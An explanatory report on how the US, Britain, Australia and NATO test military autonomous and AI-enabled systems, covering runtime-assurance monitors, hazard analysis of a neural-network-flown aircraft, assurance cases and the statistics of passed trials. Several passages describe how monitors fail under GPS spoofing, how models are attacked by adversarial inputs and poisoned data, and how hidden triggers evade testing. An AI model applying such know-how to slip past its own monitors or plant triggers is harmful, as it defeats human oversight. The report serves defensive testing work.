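The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains much of the practical advice on autonomous systems that Manual 5000.101 lacks. The department's acting head of developmental testing signed it on September 30, 2025. It is nearly 200 pages long and describes 29 methods. It covers military machines that act physically on their own, whether they learned their behaviour or follow complex hand-written rules.

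The guidebook states that it "is not a directive". Its main readers are independent government test teams, who can ignore it without breaking any rule. The department can therefore use it to recommend methods that are still too unproven to require, and to discuss systems that learned by trial and error, which the manual excludes. But a programme manager who is short of time or money can also skip any of it.

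The guidebook grew out of workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and was planned for publication in 2024, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the Department of War office responsible. The department describes the guidebook as a snapshot and intends to update it fairly often.

### Testing throughout a system's life

The Pentagon has traditionally run developmental and operational tests one after the other, each to support a particular decision. It proposes replacing this sequence with testing that begins while engineers are still writing a system's requirements and continues after the system enters service.

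The traditional route assumes a system stays the same once delivered, but an autonomous vehicle may get new software every week or even every day. A few may also keep learning in the field. In one of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle learns to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could matter a great deal in a brown landscape. Test results for such a vehicle cover only its behavior at the time of the test.

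A binding directive already requires testing autonomous weapons after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. The guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to unarmed systems too.

Running a full set of trials for every update would be expensive, so the department suggests isolating safety-critical software from the rest. A change to less important code would then need only a small test. This should work well for a map display, but it is less helpful for a retrained vision model because the planner and the controller both depend on the model's output.

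The department also recommends a single test team instead of separate ones. This avoids repeated work, but testers who have spent three years helping to improve a vehicle may find it harder to fail it. The guidebook acknowledges a conflict between the speed and quality of testing. It also notes that contracts may not provide for continuous testing and that current policy "does not always support" it.

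### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simpler program monitors the autonomy software while the vehicle is operating. The monitor compares measurements such as height, speed and position with fixed limits. If the vehicle is about to exceed a limit, the monitor takes over and puts the vehicle in a safe state, for example by stopping it or handing control to a human pilot.

The Department of Defense calls the monitor a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. Engineers can therefore check it far more thoroughly than a neural network. It also works with any algorithm that fits its interface, so a team can retrain the model without rebuilding the monitor. Because the monitor serves as a backup, the team can also try riskier tests. The guidebook also allows monitors to use machine learning to detect unusual behaviour, but this would bring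 back part of the problem that a simple monitor is meant to avoid.

A test with a monitor can show that the vehicle stayed within its limits, but the vehicle may still have failed its mission. A truck that the monitor stops 40 times in ten kilometres may be safe and still deliver its load too late. Testers therefore need to count the monitor's interventions as well as the accidents, or they will miss how badly the autonomy is performing.

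The department calls deciding where the limits should be "a significant challenge". A minimum height is easy to specify, but "Do not drive into a ditch" is much harder because the monitor would have to recognise ditches, which is the learned model's job. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) studied a case better suited to a monitor, in which a neural network flew an uncrewed aircraft in formation with a crewed one. The monitor prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area, and both tasks depend mostly on positions and distances.

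The department claims that runtime assurance also helps against adversaries, by countering corrupted code and checking commands. It should help against some adversarial inputs too. If a mislabelled object makes the model command a steep dive, a monitor that reads only height and speed can still prevent a crash. Spoofing is harder to counter. If the monitor and the autonomy get their position from the same satellite receiver, a false signal gives both the wrong position, and the monitor won't stop the aircraft from leaving the permitted area. A monitor with an independent sensor would be more useful in a contested environment.

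### The aircraft flown by a neural network

One of the guidebook's examples shows how safeguards of this kind can fall short. In 2023 Ryan Bowers, an Air Force flight test engineer, and John Thomas of MIT published a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. They identified the aircraft as the XQ-58A in later slides, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). The XQ-58A belongs to the largest of the Pentagon's five classes of drone, and machine-learning agents first flew a drone of that class in a test in July 2023.

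The agents had learned by trial and error in a simulator. They set the throttle, the rate of roll, and how sharply the aircraft pulled up or pushed down. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes. A crewed aircraft flew nearby to observe, so an error could have killed someone.

The aircraft, the agents and the test procedures all had safeguards. The aircraft reduced any excessive command to a permitted maximum and switched off the agent if it flew outside set speeds and heights. The agents had been trained to respect the limits and could also switch themselves off. A remote pilot could disable the agents at any time.

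Bowers and Thomas used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts as well as by broken parts. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft and what information each controller receives. For every command, they ask whether it could cause harm if a controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time or continued it for the wrong length of time. They then work out why that might happen.

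In one example in the slides, a drone is low on fuel. Its software detects sideways drift at altitude, assumes there is a strong crosswind at the landing site, and abandons the landing. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he expects the drone to land and does not order it to until too late. No component has failed, so a review limited to component failures could miss the danger.

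For the XQ-58A, the analysts assumed that the neural network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would be enough, rather than trying to predict what it would do. The work took 11 days over three sessions, including training in the method.

The team found that the aircraft's command limits checked each command separately, so the agent could combine permitted commands in a dangerous way. The limits also didn't account for earlier commands, so the agent could have rocked the aircraft more and more violently. The team could not easily adjust the heights and speeds at which the aircraft switched off the agent, so they could not test that mechanism without taking the aircraft to its real limits.

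The handover between human and machine was also flawed. The pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control. Confusion about who was flying could have been catastrophic, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The automatic manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the pilot also introduced new risks.

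The analysis took place after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. It found 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. The abstract and slides describe the main findings without giving totals or the severity of each issue.

This is good evidence that the mandatory reviews missed important hazards, but weaker evidence that STPA is the best way to find them. No second team spent 11 days on another method for comparison, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, so some of the 50 issues may have been very unlikely to cause an accident. But even if half of them were minor, the gaps in the command limits and the pilot's display would easily justify the 11 days.

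The study also supports the guidebook's case for testing early. Bowers and Thomas called the safeguards "effective but imperfect" and complained that some problems needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed. New procedures could reduce the risks but were often heavy-handed. Bowers and Thomas recommended doing the analysis during design, when engineers can still change the aircraft.

In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2025), Senczyszyn argues that standard System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is "not sufficient" for systems that learn by trial and error. STPA assumes that an agent might do anything, so it identifies which actions would be dangerous but not which of them the agent's training has made likely. Senczyszyn proposes a seven-step process that also examines the simulator, the rewards and the training, and has demonstrated it on drone navigation.

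Bowers and Thomas were concerned with accidents, not attacks, but part of their approach applies to both. If analysts assume the agent might issue any command, their analysis covers dangerous commands whether they result from poor training or from an opponent's adversarial input. An analysis for a contested environment would also have to assume that the safeguards can fail. A remote pilot cannot switch off the agent if an opponent has jammed the radio link, and an automatic height limit needs a correct height measurement. The guidebook refers readers to a version of STPA for security.

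### Assurance cases

A test programme can produce thousands of results without showing whether a vehicle is fit for use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure and fit for a stated purpose. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. The Department of Defense also recommends listing and answering "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

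Suppose a team claims that a supply truck will stay on the road when an opponent jams its satellite navigation. The team has to show that the software detects the loss of signal, that the truck can estimate its position well enough from landmarks, and that it stops when the estimate becomes too uncertain. The team offers 80 successful drives as evidence, but a critic points out that all of them took place in dry weather on a range full of landmarks. The team must either test the truck elsewhere or limit its claim to places like that range.

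The main benefit of an assurance case is that a missing test is much easier to spot in an argument than in a table of results. The method also suits systems that change often. If the case records which evidence supports which claim, a team that retrains a truck's vision model can see which claims need new tests.

An assurance case does not create evidence, however, and a well-organised argument can make weak tests look better than they are. The department warns that these cases take a lot of time, can become very complicated, and make it hard to calculate how much confidence the overall conclusion deserves. A developer who writes its own case may also choose only defeaters it can answer. Letting an independent tester add some would be sensible, particularly about what an opponent might do.

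### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing even after it has accepted them, because many of the most serious failures are very rare. For example, a trial of 200 missions would have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 missions, while a fleet of 100 vehicles each completing one mission a day would encounter it about every 100 days.

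The guidebook recommends monitoring vehicles in service, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios, and having red teams attack them. Such tests involve the real product, its ordinary users and conditions that no test range can reproduce. But they cost money and may disrupt operations, and the department worries about data security. Some faults will appear only after soldiers have begun to rely on the vehicle.

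Peacetime monitoring reveals little about how the vehicle handles interference, because few opponents will be attacking it. In another of the guidebook's examples, the military buys a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS for use in a minor conflict, then needs it in a major one where GPS is unavailable. A commander would learn almost nothing about how the aircraft would navigate in the second conflict from thousands of hours of good service in the first. Regular red-team attacks would be more informative.

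### Adversarial testing

The guidebook addresses interference most directly through adversarial testing, in which a team simulates an opponent, sometimes using AI, to find a system's weaknesses and measure their potential effect on the mission. The Department of Defense recommends repeating the tests with different kinds of attack as the team learns more about the system, and checking that the system's built-in defences work.

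If such a test stops the vehicle, the team has found a weakness that it can study and perhaps repair, but a vehicle that survives has withstood only the attacks the team tried. The department warns that the assumed opponent may not resemble a real one. More effort will not entirely solve this problem, because other countries hide their capabilities and deliberately mislead American observers, as the guidebook notes in its discussion of data. A red team that can invent its own attacks may be a better guide than one that follows a script based on intelligence reports.

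The guidebook explains clearly how an opponent can exploit data links and learned models, but the Pentagon admits that there are "few proven" techniques for testing how well a system detects and copes with such problems. The guidebook lists 13 methods that can help with exploitable weaknesses, but most are general, such as assurance cases and continuous testing.

The guidebook devotes about two pages to adversarial testing. They do not mention jamming or spoofing by name, or explain how strong an attack should be, how much the attackers should know about the system, or when a team has tried enough attacks. The only further reading they cite is a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation. This kind of work uses a computer to search for situations in which a vehicle fails. It can find faults that a human tester would miss, but the "adversary"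 is a search program with much more control over the simulated world than a real opponent would have over the real one.

Some of this vagueness is justified. The guidebook is public, so it should not contain instructions for attacking American vehicles, and the department cannot recommend proven techniques where none exist. But the guidebook could have advised teams to test with several levels of access to the model, an approach that DARPA had already described in its published plans for SABER. It also does not yet list the ranges and laboratories where teams could run these tests, though the department has promised to add this list in a later edition.

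### What the February guidebook adds

The same office had published its guidebook on AI-enabled systems seven months earlier. That guidebook covers the model and its data more than the whole vehicle, which makes it more useful for some questions about robustness. In it, the Department of Defense warns that frequent changes to a system make it even harder to generalise from any one test. The department wants testers involved from the start of a model's development, because developers keep refining the model and each refinement may need a new evaluation.

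The February guidebook also devotes about seven pages to mathematical proof techniques known as formal methods. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size to a picture of a tank will alter the model's label. Such a proof is stronger than any number of successful tests because it covers every change below that size, including those nobody thought to try.

The proof applies only to that picture and to changes below that size. An opponent who hides half the tank or puts a new object in front of it changes the picture by far more. The Department of Defense notes more generally in the September guidebook that a proof covers only the circumstances in its specification. It adds that proofs can require too much computing for large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world. Testers therefore still need to put physical objects in front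 of a camera.

The February guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, the method used to train the XQ-58A's agents, for a later edition. For now, teams testing such an agent will find the September guidebook more useful, especially its advice on monitors and hazard analysis.

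## British, Australian and NATO rules for testing military AI

Britain's main rules for military AI are in one directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a rulebook for the whole Ministry of Defence. The public part, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers everything from target-recognition software to language models used in personnel work. It also covers systems that learned by trial and error, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing excludes along with generative AI.

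The directive is less detailed than the American manual. It sets no pass marks, and its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, so even requirements worded with "must" allow some flexibility. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool made with Dstl.

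### What a British team must show

A project team must define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The team must show that the AI performs acceptably throughout this domain, including at its limits and in realistic edge cases, and behaves safely outside it. The evidence must be stronger when a failure could do more harm.

The ministry requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the developers' results. Unlike the Pentagon, the ministry does not explicitly bar developers from seeing the verification data. It recommends collecting that data separately "where possible", but also lets teams split one dataset into three. If all the pictures in that dataset came from one camera, the verification score will be weak evidence of how well the model works with another.

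The British rule on retraining is stricter than the American one. A British team must test both existing and new behaviours whenever it updates the AI, to rule out problems such as catastrophic forgetting, whereas an American programme manager writes the criteria that trigger a new test. Taken literally, the British rule requires a team that retrains a drone's model three times in a day to test it three times, though the ministry does not specify how thoroughly.

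### Attacks and the design domain

The ministry defines robustness as the ability to respond appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. It deals with attacks mainly under security. Teams must analyse threats to the AI, its data and its supply chain, including poisoned data and misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. They must also put safeguards in place and tell the risk owner about every known weakness that remains.

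The public part of JSP 936 does not require a red team to try these attacks on the finished vehicle, whereas American live-fire testing must include them. A British team could therefore comply by carefully analysing the attacks on paper, which is easier than carrying them out. However, a team with a high-risk system would struggle to justify much confidence in it that way.

What the team has to show also depends on how it defines the design domain. Suppose a supply truck will serve where an opponent jams satellite navigation. If the domain includes jamming, the team has to show that the truck still performs acceptably when jammed. If the domain leaves jamming out, the team has to show only that the truck behaves safely, so a truck that stops whenever it loses the signal might pass.

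The ministry partly closes this gap. Requirements must state the operating context clearly, so a reviewer can question any that omit jamming. When the military buys a civilian robot, the team must also identify how military use differs from the use it was designed for, and test the AI to measure how much its performance drops. The ministry specifically names hostile action as one such difference.

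### Who accepts the risk in Britain

The level of approval depends on a project's "ethical risk" rating, which also covers reliability and security because the ministry counts them among its ethical principles.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
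| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army |

The rating is based on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Assuming that they work is questionable when an opponent is trying to defeat them. A drone whose model is easily fooled might get a low rating because an operator checks every label, but the operator cannot check them if an opponent jams the link. A careful team would also rate the risk with the operator cut off.

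Each organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that suitable checks exist. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. These officers do not test or certify systems themselves (UK Ministry of Defence, *Laying the Groundwork*, 2025), so they depend on other people's evidence. In some organisations, the technical experts who advise them do so on top of their main jobs.

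By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed a RAISO, but the ministry said its implementation of responsible AI was at "a formative stage". A few organisations reported that they were not yet using AI.

### Australia's policy

Australia's first government-wide AI policy exempted Defence and the intelligence agencies, as Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) contains the newest rules for the military. It covers AI from research to disposal, including frontier models, but is only about ten pages long.

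The department's main requirement is that an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answers for each AI system. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them before handing responsibility to the next Accountable Officer. Earlier officers remain accountable for their own decisions. This arrangement is simpler than the British one and makes it easier to find out who accepted a particular weakness.

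The department requires AI to perform reliably in well-defined uses, "with resilience to change or interference", and to have provisions for failure. "Interference" could cover jamming, spoofing and adversarial inputs, but the department does not define it. The department lists "robust Test and Evaluation" among its controls without saying who should test, whether developers may see the test data, or when a retrained model needs a new test. It also has not published a scale for referring riskier projects to more senior officials.

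An officer could therefore accept a drone after five flights in good weather and still comply with the published text, as long as they considered this proportionate to the risk and documented it. The department may well have stricter internal rules, since it describes its controls as layers of policies, processes and procedures.

Australia must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Department staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when an AI-enabled weapon needs this review. Lawyers can hardly judge a weapon's normal use without knowing how often it misidentifies a target, but the department does not say what test evidence they should receive.

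### NATO's plan for alliance-wide testing

In July 2024 NATO published a summary of its revised AI strategy. NATO promised "key elements" of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. It also wanted to develop a baseline recommendation of best practice for testing and certification. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) described this as much more detailed than the brief suggestions about testing in the 2021 strategy. The promise was still modest, because sharing a group of test centres does not require them to run the same tests.

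DIANA's network has 182 test centres in 28 countries, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. NATO announced the expansion from 90 centres in March 2024, four months before it published the strategy, so the expansion is not evidence of progress on the strategy.

In June 2025, six countries agreed to establish a network of Innovation Ranges. Finland's range held the first event that December, and Latvia's range for uncrewed systems began its first testing campaign in March 2026. In October, the Latvian Ministry of Defence announced NATO trials of communications, counter-drone and deep-strike technology at two Latvian bases (*Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments*, 2026). Latvia has also opened a centre, with American participation, for developing and testing military technology, including AI and next-generation communications (Militarnyi,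 *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation*, 2026).

Some of this work involves deliberate interference. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, reported mixed results from counter-drone tests, and an officer there said drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the means of stopping them. Such tests assess the interceptor, but the same flights could also show how well the target drone copes with being attacked, if someone recorded that. In November 2026 Latvia offered another range for testing electronic warfare equipment, according to Teige (2026), in *Latvia Offers a Testing Ground*. That range would suit trials of autonomous vehicles under jamming, though the offer was aimed at helping Ukraine.

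NATO has made less visible progress on certification. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and was due to finish it that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The British ministry described the standard as still in development in November 2024. NATO's timeline, updated on November 30, 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion.

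Once finished, the standard will bind NATO's own bodies but not member countries, which "may choose" whether to use the board's toolkits, according to NATO's plans for the board. A Pentagon official said at a conference that his team had developed a version of its own toolkit with NATO. He told Breaking Defense afterwards that the NATO version was not public.

NATO's more recent plans focus on speed. Under a 2025 plan, allies aim to adopt new technology within 24 months, with "NATO standards of approval" to build trust. In July 2026, the allies announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that are "NATO-tested". Buyers will need to know what testing the label requires, because a system tested only against one cheap drone in clear weather could in principle carry it.

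### REPMUS

REPMUS (Robotic Experimentation and Prototyping with Maritime Unmanned Systems) is an annual exercise that the Portuguese Navy holds with NATO. In September 2026 it involved more than 3,700 participants and 300 uncrewed systems, with representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026).

In one scenario, a Portuguese frigate patrolled with an escort of up to 30 uncrewed boats and aircraft while more than 60 others attacked it. Nordic, Baltic and Ukrainian participants played the enemy, using their aircraft to find the frigate and guide their boats towards it. The defence outlet Warsight reported in *REPMUS 26* (2026) that the outcome was not discussed at the time.

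This was a demanding test of tactics, but attacking a frigate does not necessarily mean attacking the autonomy of the boats defending it. The closest public sign of electronic interference is in Espada & Escudo's *UFORCE empenhou 11 drones marítimos e 8 drones aéreos em acções multipropósito* (2026), a Portuguese blog post about one company's sea drones. The sea drones included an electronic warfare version, and the company's drones played both friendly and enemy forces. The post does not report whether anyone used the electronic warfare equipment against another participant's drones, or with what effect.

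The exercise did show that common standards can work. Participants ran the scenario with nine separate command systems, which could exchange data because they all followed a NATO standard, STANAG 4817. A Portuguese officer said that every system received the same feed and showed the same picture. However, sharing a feed also means that one false report could mislead everyone at once. A robustness trial could introduce such a report and measure how long participants took to notice.

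Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?* argued in June 2026 that NATO still lacked a way to turn these experiments into operational capability across the alliance. Shared test records would help, because a navy that missed the exercise cannot learn much about a boat's reliability just from knowing that the boat took part.

### Accepting an ally's test results

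Neither NATO members nor the AUKUS partners have publicly agreed to recognise one another's AI test results. The 2024 AUKUS agreement on shared AI may contain such terms, but its published aims, to evaluate resilience and make systems interoperable, do not establish whether it does. Since 2021, NATO has accepted that countries may test AI through their own certification procedures, but it does not require other countries to accept the results.

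When Britain uses foreign AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and someone must provide a statement of ethical assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence does not say whether an ally's test report is enough to meet these requirements. When Britain sends AI abroad, the RAISO only "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy. The ministry called ethical and technical interoperability with partners "a live discussion". The Australian policy does not specifically cover foreign-trained models or foreign test results.

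Allies should accept each other's measurements more readily than each other's verdicts on whether a system is fit for use. If Australian testers report that one version of a model recognised 950 of 1,000 vehicles, British testers can use that figure, provided they know what the pictures showed and how the Australians chose them. The Australians' judgement that the model is acceptable for service is harder to transfer, because it depends on the mission and on how much risk a country will take. A model that misses one vehicle in 20 may be fine for mapping traffic but not for warning a convoy of an ambush.

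A common test standard would make the measurements easier to compare, but assessors may still disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about civilian AI, lists among its main findings that it is difficult to find objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so that different auditors would ideally reach the same result. Another finding was a conflict between protecting a supplier's intellectual property and showing the evidence for safety. A supplier could keep part of the argument hidden, but an ally would then have to trust whoever had seen it.

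Shared datasets raise a similar problem, because verification pictures that Britain gave Australia could end up in the training data. Australia could instead send its model to Britain, where testers would run it on their own pictures and return only a score. The pictures would stay secret, but Australia would have to hand over the model, and its engineers would not learn which vehicles the model had missed.

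Secrecy may prevent even that. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as the data, and sometimes more highly because it combines so much of it. The British also require information on a model's known errors and weaknesses before anyone reuses it. Allies need this information most, but the country that developed the model may be reluctant to share it because it is also what an opponent would most like to have.

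Export controls can limit what a country does with a system after receiving it. The ministry tells British teams to check foreign restrictions on data and algorithms as well as on models, so that Britain can maintain, modify and upgrade what it buys. A licence that covered only the finished model could let Britain use it but not retrain it when the enemy introduced a new vehicle.

### An Australian model on a British drone

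The table shows which public rules would apply if the Australian Department of Defence trained a model to recognise military vehicles and Britain loaded it onto a surveillance drone with a different camera.

| Step | Public rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Australia trains and tests the model | Australian: the Accountable Officer documents and accepts the risks | How much testing is enough, and whether anyone must attack the model |
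| Australia sends the model to Britain | British: the team should check foreign export restrictions. The Australian rules on explaining risks at a handover mention only Accountable Officers, who are Australian officials | Which test records go with the model |
| Britain accepts the model | British: the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the risk owner must have enough information about its weaknesses | Whether an Australian test report is enough |
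| Britain loads it onto the drone | British: engineers must analyse and deal with the differences between the two aircraft | How much of the Australian evidence still counts |
| A joint team retrains it in the field | British, for the British drone: someone must test old and new behaviours | Who runs the test, and whether Australia must repeat it before using the new version |
| The drone misidentifies a vehicle | Both: British officials answer for its use, and Australian officials for their contribution | Whether either country must tell the other |

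If Britain supplied the model to Australia instead, the gaps would be larger. An Australian officer would have to accept and document the risks, as for any other system, but would find nothing in Australia's published policy on how to check a foreign model or what to ask the British for.

The British team would not need to repeat everything. Suppose the model scored 95 per cent in Australia, and British testers show it 100 new pictures from their own drone's camera. If it recognises only 88 vehicles, its accuracy has probably fallen, because a model that was still 95 per cent accurate would score 88 or lower less than once in 200 such tests. A score of 92 would be inconclusive, because the same model would score 92 or lower about one time in eight by chance, so the team would need to test it on more pictures.

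Such a quick check can show whether the new camera or landscape has made the model much worse, but it reveals almost nothing about attacks. Even if the Australian drone had flown well under jamming, that result might not hold for the British one, which might have a different receiver and radio link and operators with different orders for lost contact. Britain would have to repeat the jamming test on its own aircraft. Results for adversarial inputs might carry over better because the model is the same, but the new camera changes what reaches it. An input that failed to fool the model in Australia could still fool it in Britain, so the British team would need to repeat those tests too.

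## How much a passed trial proves about a learned system

The allies have attacked vehicles in some trials and flown learned models in others, but no government has published results from a trial that clearly did both. The table compares the main trials and rules.

| Case | Target of the attack | Attacker | Measure | Published | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORVICE, 2023 | Radio links, optical sensors, positioning and timing signals | Australian government scientists | Completed missions and network connectivity | Kinds of attack, no results | Not stated |
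| AUKUS shared-model trials, 2023 to 2026 | None reported | None reported | Target recognition and data sharing | Descriptions, no scores | Teams retrain in the field, checks unpublished |
| SABER, from 2026 | AI in an off-road vehicle, then in drones | Government staff and contractors | Lost performance, time and cost of the attack | Design and scoring formula, no results | Old attacks may stop working, and the red team may corrupt the new training data |
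| Pentagon Manual 5000.101, 2024 | The complete system (attacks on the model alone are optional) | Live-fire testers | Model accuracy and effect on the mission | The rules | The programme manager's written criteria trigger new tests |
| Pentagon autonomy guidebook, 2025 | The system, including its built-in defences | A team simulating an opponent | Effect on the mission | Advice | Testing continues throughout the system's life |
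| British JSP 936, 2024 | Threats analysed on paper | None required in the public part | Performance inside and outside the design domain | First part of the rules | The team tests old and new behaviours after every update |
| Australian policy, 2026 | "Interference", undefined | Not specified | Reliability in well-defined uses | The policy | Not specified |

The trials and the American and British rules all cover the whole vehicle or system as well as the model. Both countries' rules also call for new tests when a model changes, though the British rule is stricter. TORVICE had the most independent attackers, since they came from a different country than the vehicles. SABER is the only case in which a red team is known to be targeting learned models on real vehicles. None of the learned systems in the table has a public failure rate under attack.

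Even a published rate would need careful reading, because a trial in which every run succeeds proves less than it seems to.

### What a run of successes shows

Take the most favourable reading of TORVICE, in which every one of the "large number of missions" succeeded. If a vehicle fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask how high p could be before such a streak became less than 5 per cent likely:

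upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a vehicle passes all 30 runs of a trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 9.5 per cent, so a vehicle that fails almost one time in ten could still have a perfect record. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent.

The same formula can be rearranged to find how many runs a target requires. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), where c is the confidence wanted and p is the failure rate to be ruled out. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,995 runs without a failure. In a 32-day trial like the one at Cultana, each of five vehicles would have to complete almost 19 runs a day. A single failure would raise the total to about 4,740.

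Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95 per cent figure means software worse than the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the software is 95 per cent likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

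How much a passed trial proves depends partly on earlier evidence, such as design reviews, hazard analyses and previous tests. For example, a vehicle might be either good, failing once in 1,000 runs, or bad, failing once in 20. Testers who thought the two equally likely beforehand would be 82 per cent sure the vehicle was good after 30 successes in a row. Testers who had given it only a 10 per cent chance of being good would be 33 per cent sure after the same trial.

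Ivrissimtzis and colleagues apply the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, but only as a rule of thumb, because some faces are harder to judge than others. Their method sets the software's cut-off age just high enough to catch every minor in the test set, so the result depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a hard case. In a simulation with 600 minors, one unusually bad estimate pushed the cut-off to 26.9 years, while a different sample of 1,500 gave only 25.1.

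Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the test results can make the software look more reliable than it is. A vehicle team could make the same mistake by adjusting how readily a truck stops until it passes the trial, then counting the passing runs as evidence.

### When an opponent picks the conditions

The formula assumes that the test conditions are a fair sample of those the vehicle will meet. The Institute for Defense Analyses doubts that testers can draw such a sample for autonomous systems even without an adversary, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will occur. An adversary makes the problem worse by seeking out the situations where the vehicle fails.

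If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 combinations of light, terrain and interference, a trial of 3,000 randomly chosen runs would miss it about 74 per cent of the time. Testers could then truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but an opponent who found a combination that triggers it and could recreate that combination might still stop the vehicle every time.

Ten test conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, but testers can cover every pair of settings from different conditions in 15 well-chosen runs. This works well if most faults come from one or two conditions and the vehicle behaves similarly at nearby settings. The Department of Defense warns in its February 2025 guidebook that learned systems often don't behave similarly at nearby settings, so standard test designs tend to make them look more predictable than they are.

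The guidebook contrasts learned models with aircraft. Physicists know that an aircraft's behaviour can change sharply near the speed of sound, so testers run extra flights there. For most learned models, no theory predicts where the sharp changes will be, and they may be scattered across the vehicle's normal operating conditions. The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with a red team looking for "failure modes lurking between the design points".

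That red team has to adapt, using the result of each run to choose the next, as an opponent would. This finds faults much faster than random sampling, but it also means that the share of failed runs can't be used to estimate how often the vehicle will fail in ordinary service. A truck that a red team stops on 15 of 20 runs may still be reliable on a quiet road.

A bound for adaptive opponents would have to count each red team, rather than each run, as one trial. If ten independent teams with the same access and a month each to prepare all failed to stop the vehicle, the formula would give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of such teams that would succeed. That is a weak result for ten months of skilled work, and it holds only if real opponents resemble the ten teams.

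Assuming the worst case would also be a mistake. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, a National Academies committee shared DARPA's doubts about laboratory attacks. It judged attacks that need unimpeded access to the model unlikely to be practical against systems with normal military protections. The committee also found that making a model more robust often makes it less accurate, so a vehicle modified this way after a trial may perform slightly worse in ordinary conditions.

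The committee also described hidden triggers that the best available tests might not detect until someone set them off. An attacker plants them by tampering with a model or its training data. Thousands of runs without a failure would be almost no evidence that a model had no trigger, because the trigger would hardly ever occur by accident.

### When the model changes between runs

A team that retrains its model weekly might fly ten versions in one long trial, with 30 successful runs each. The upper bound on each version's failure rate is then 9.5 per cent, based on its own 30 runs. Pooling all 300 runs would give a bound of 1 per cent, but that figure would not apply to any single version. A version that fails on 5 per cent of runs would have about a 21 per cent chance of completing its 30 without a failure.

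Pooling trial results across versions would be fair if the team could show that each version was at least as good as the last. Salako and Zhao note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that statisticians have methods for carrying evidence from an old system to a new one on that assumption. The assumption is in doubt for a retrained model, because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had learned earlier.

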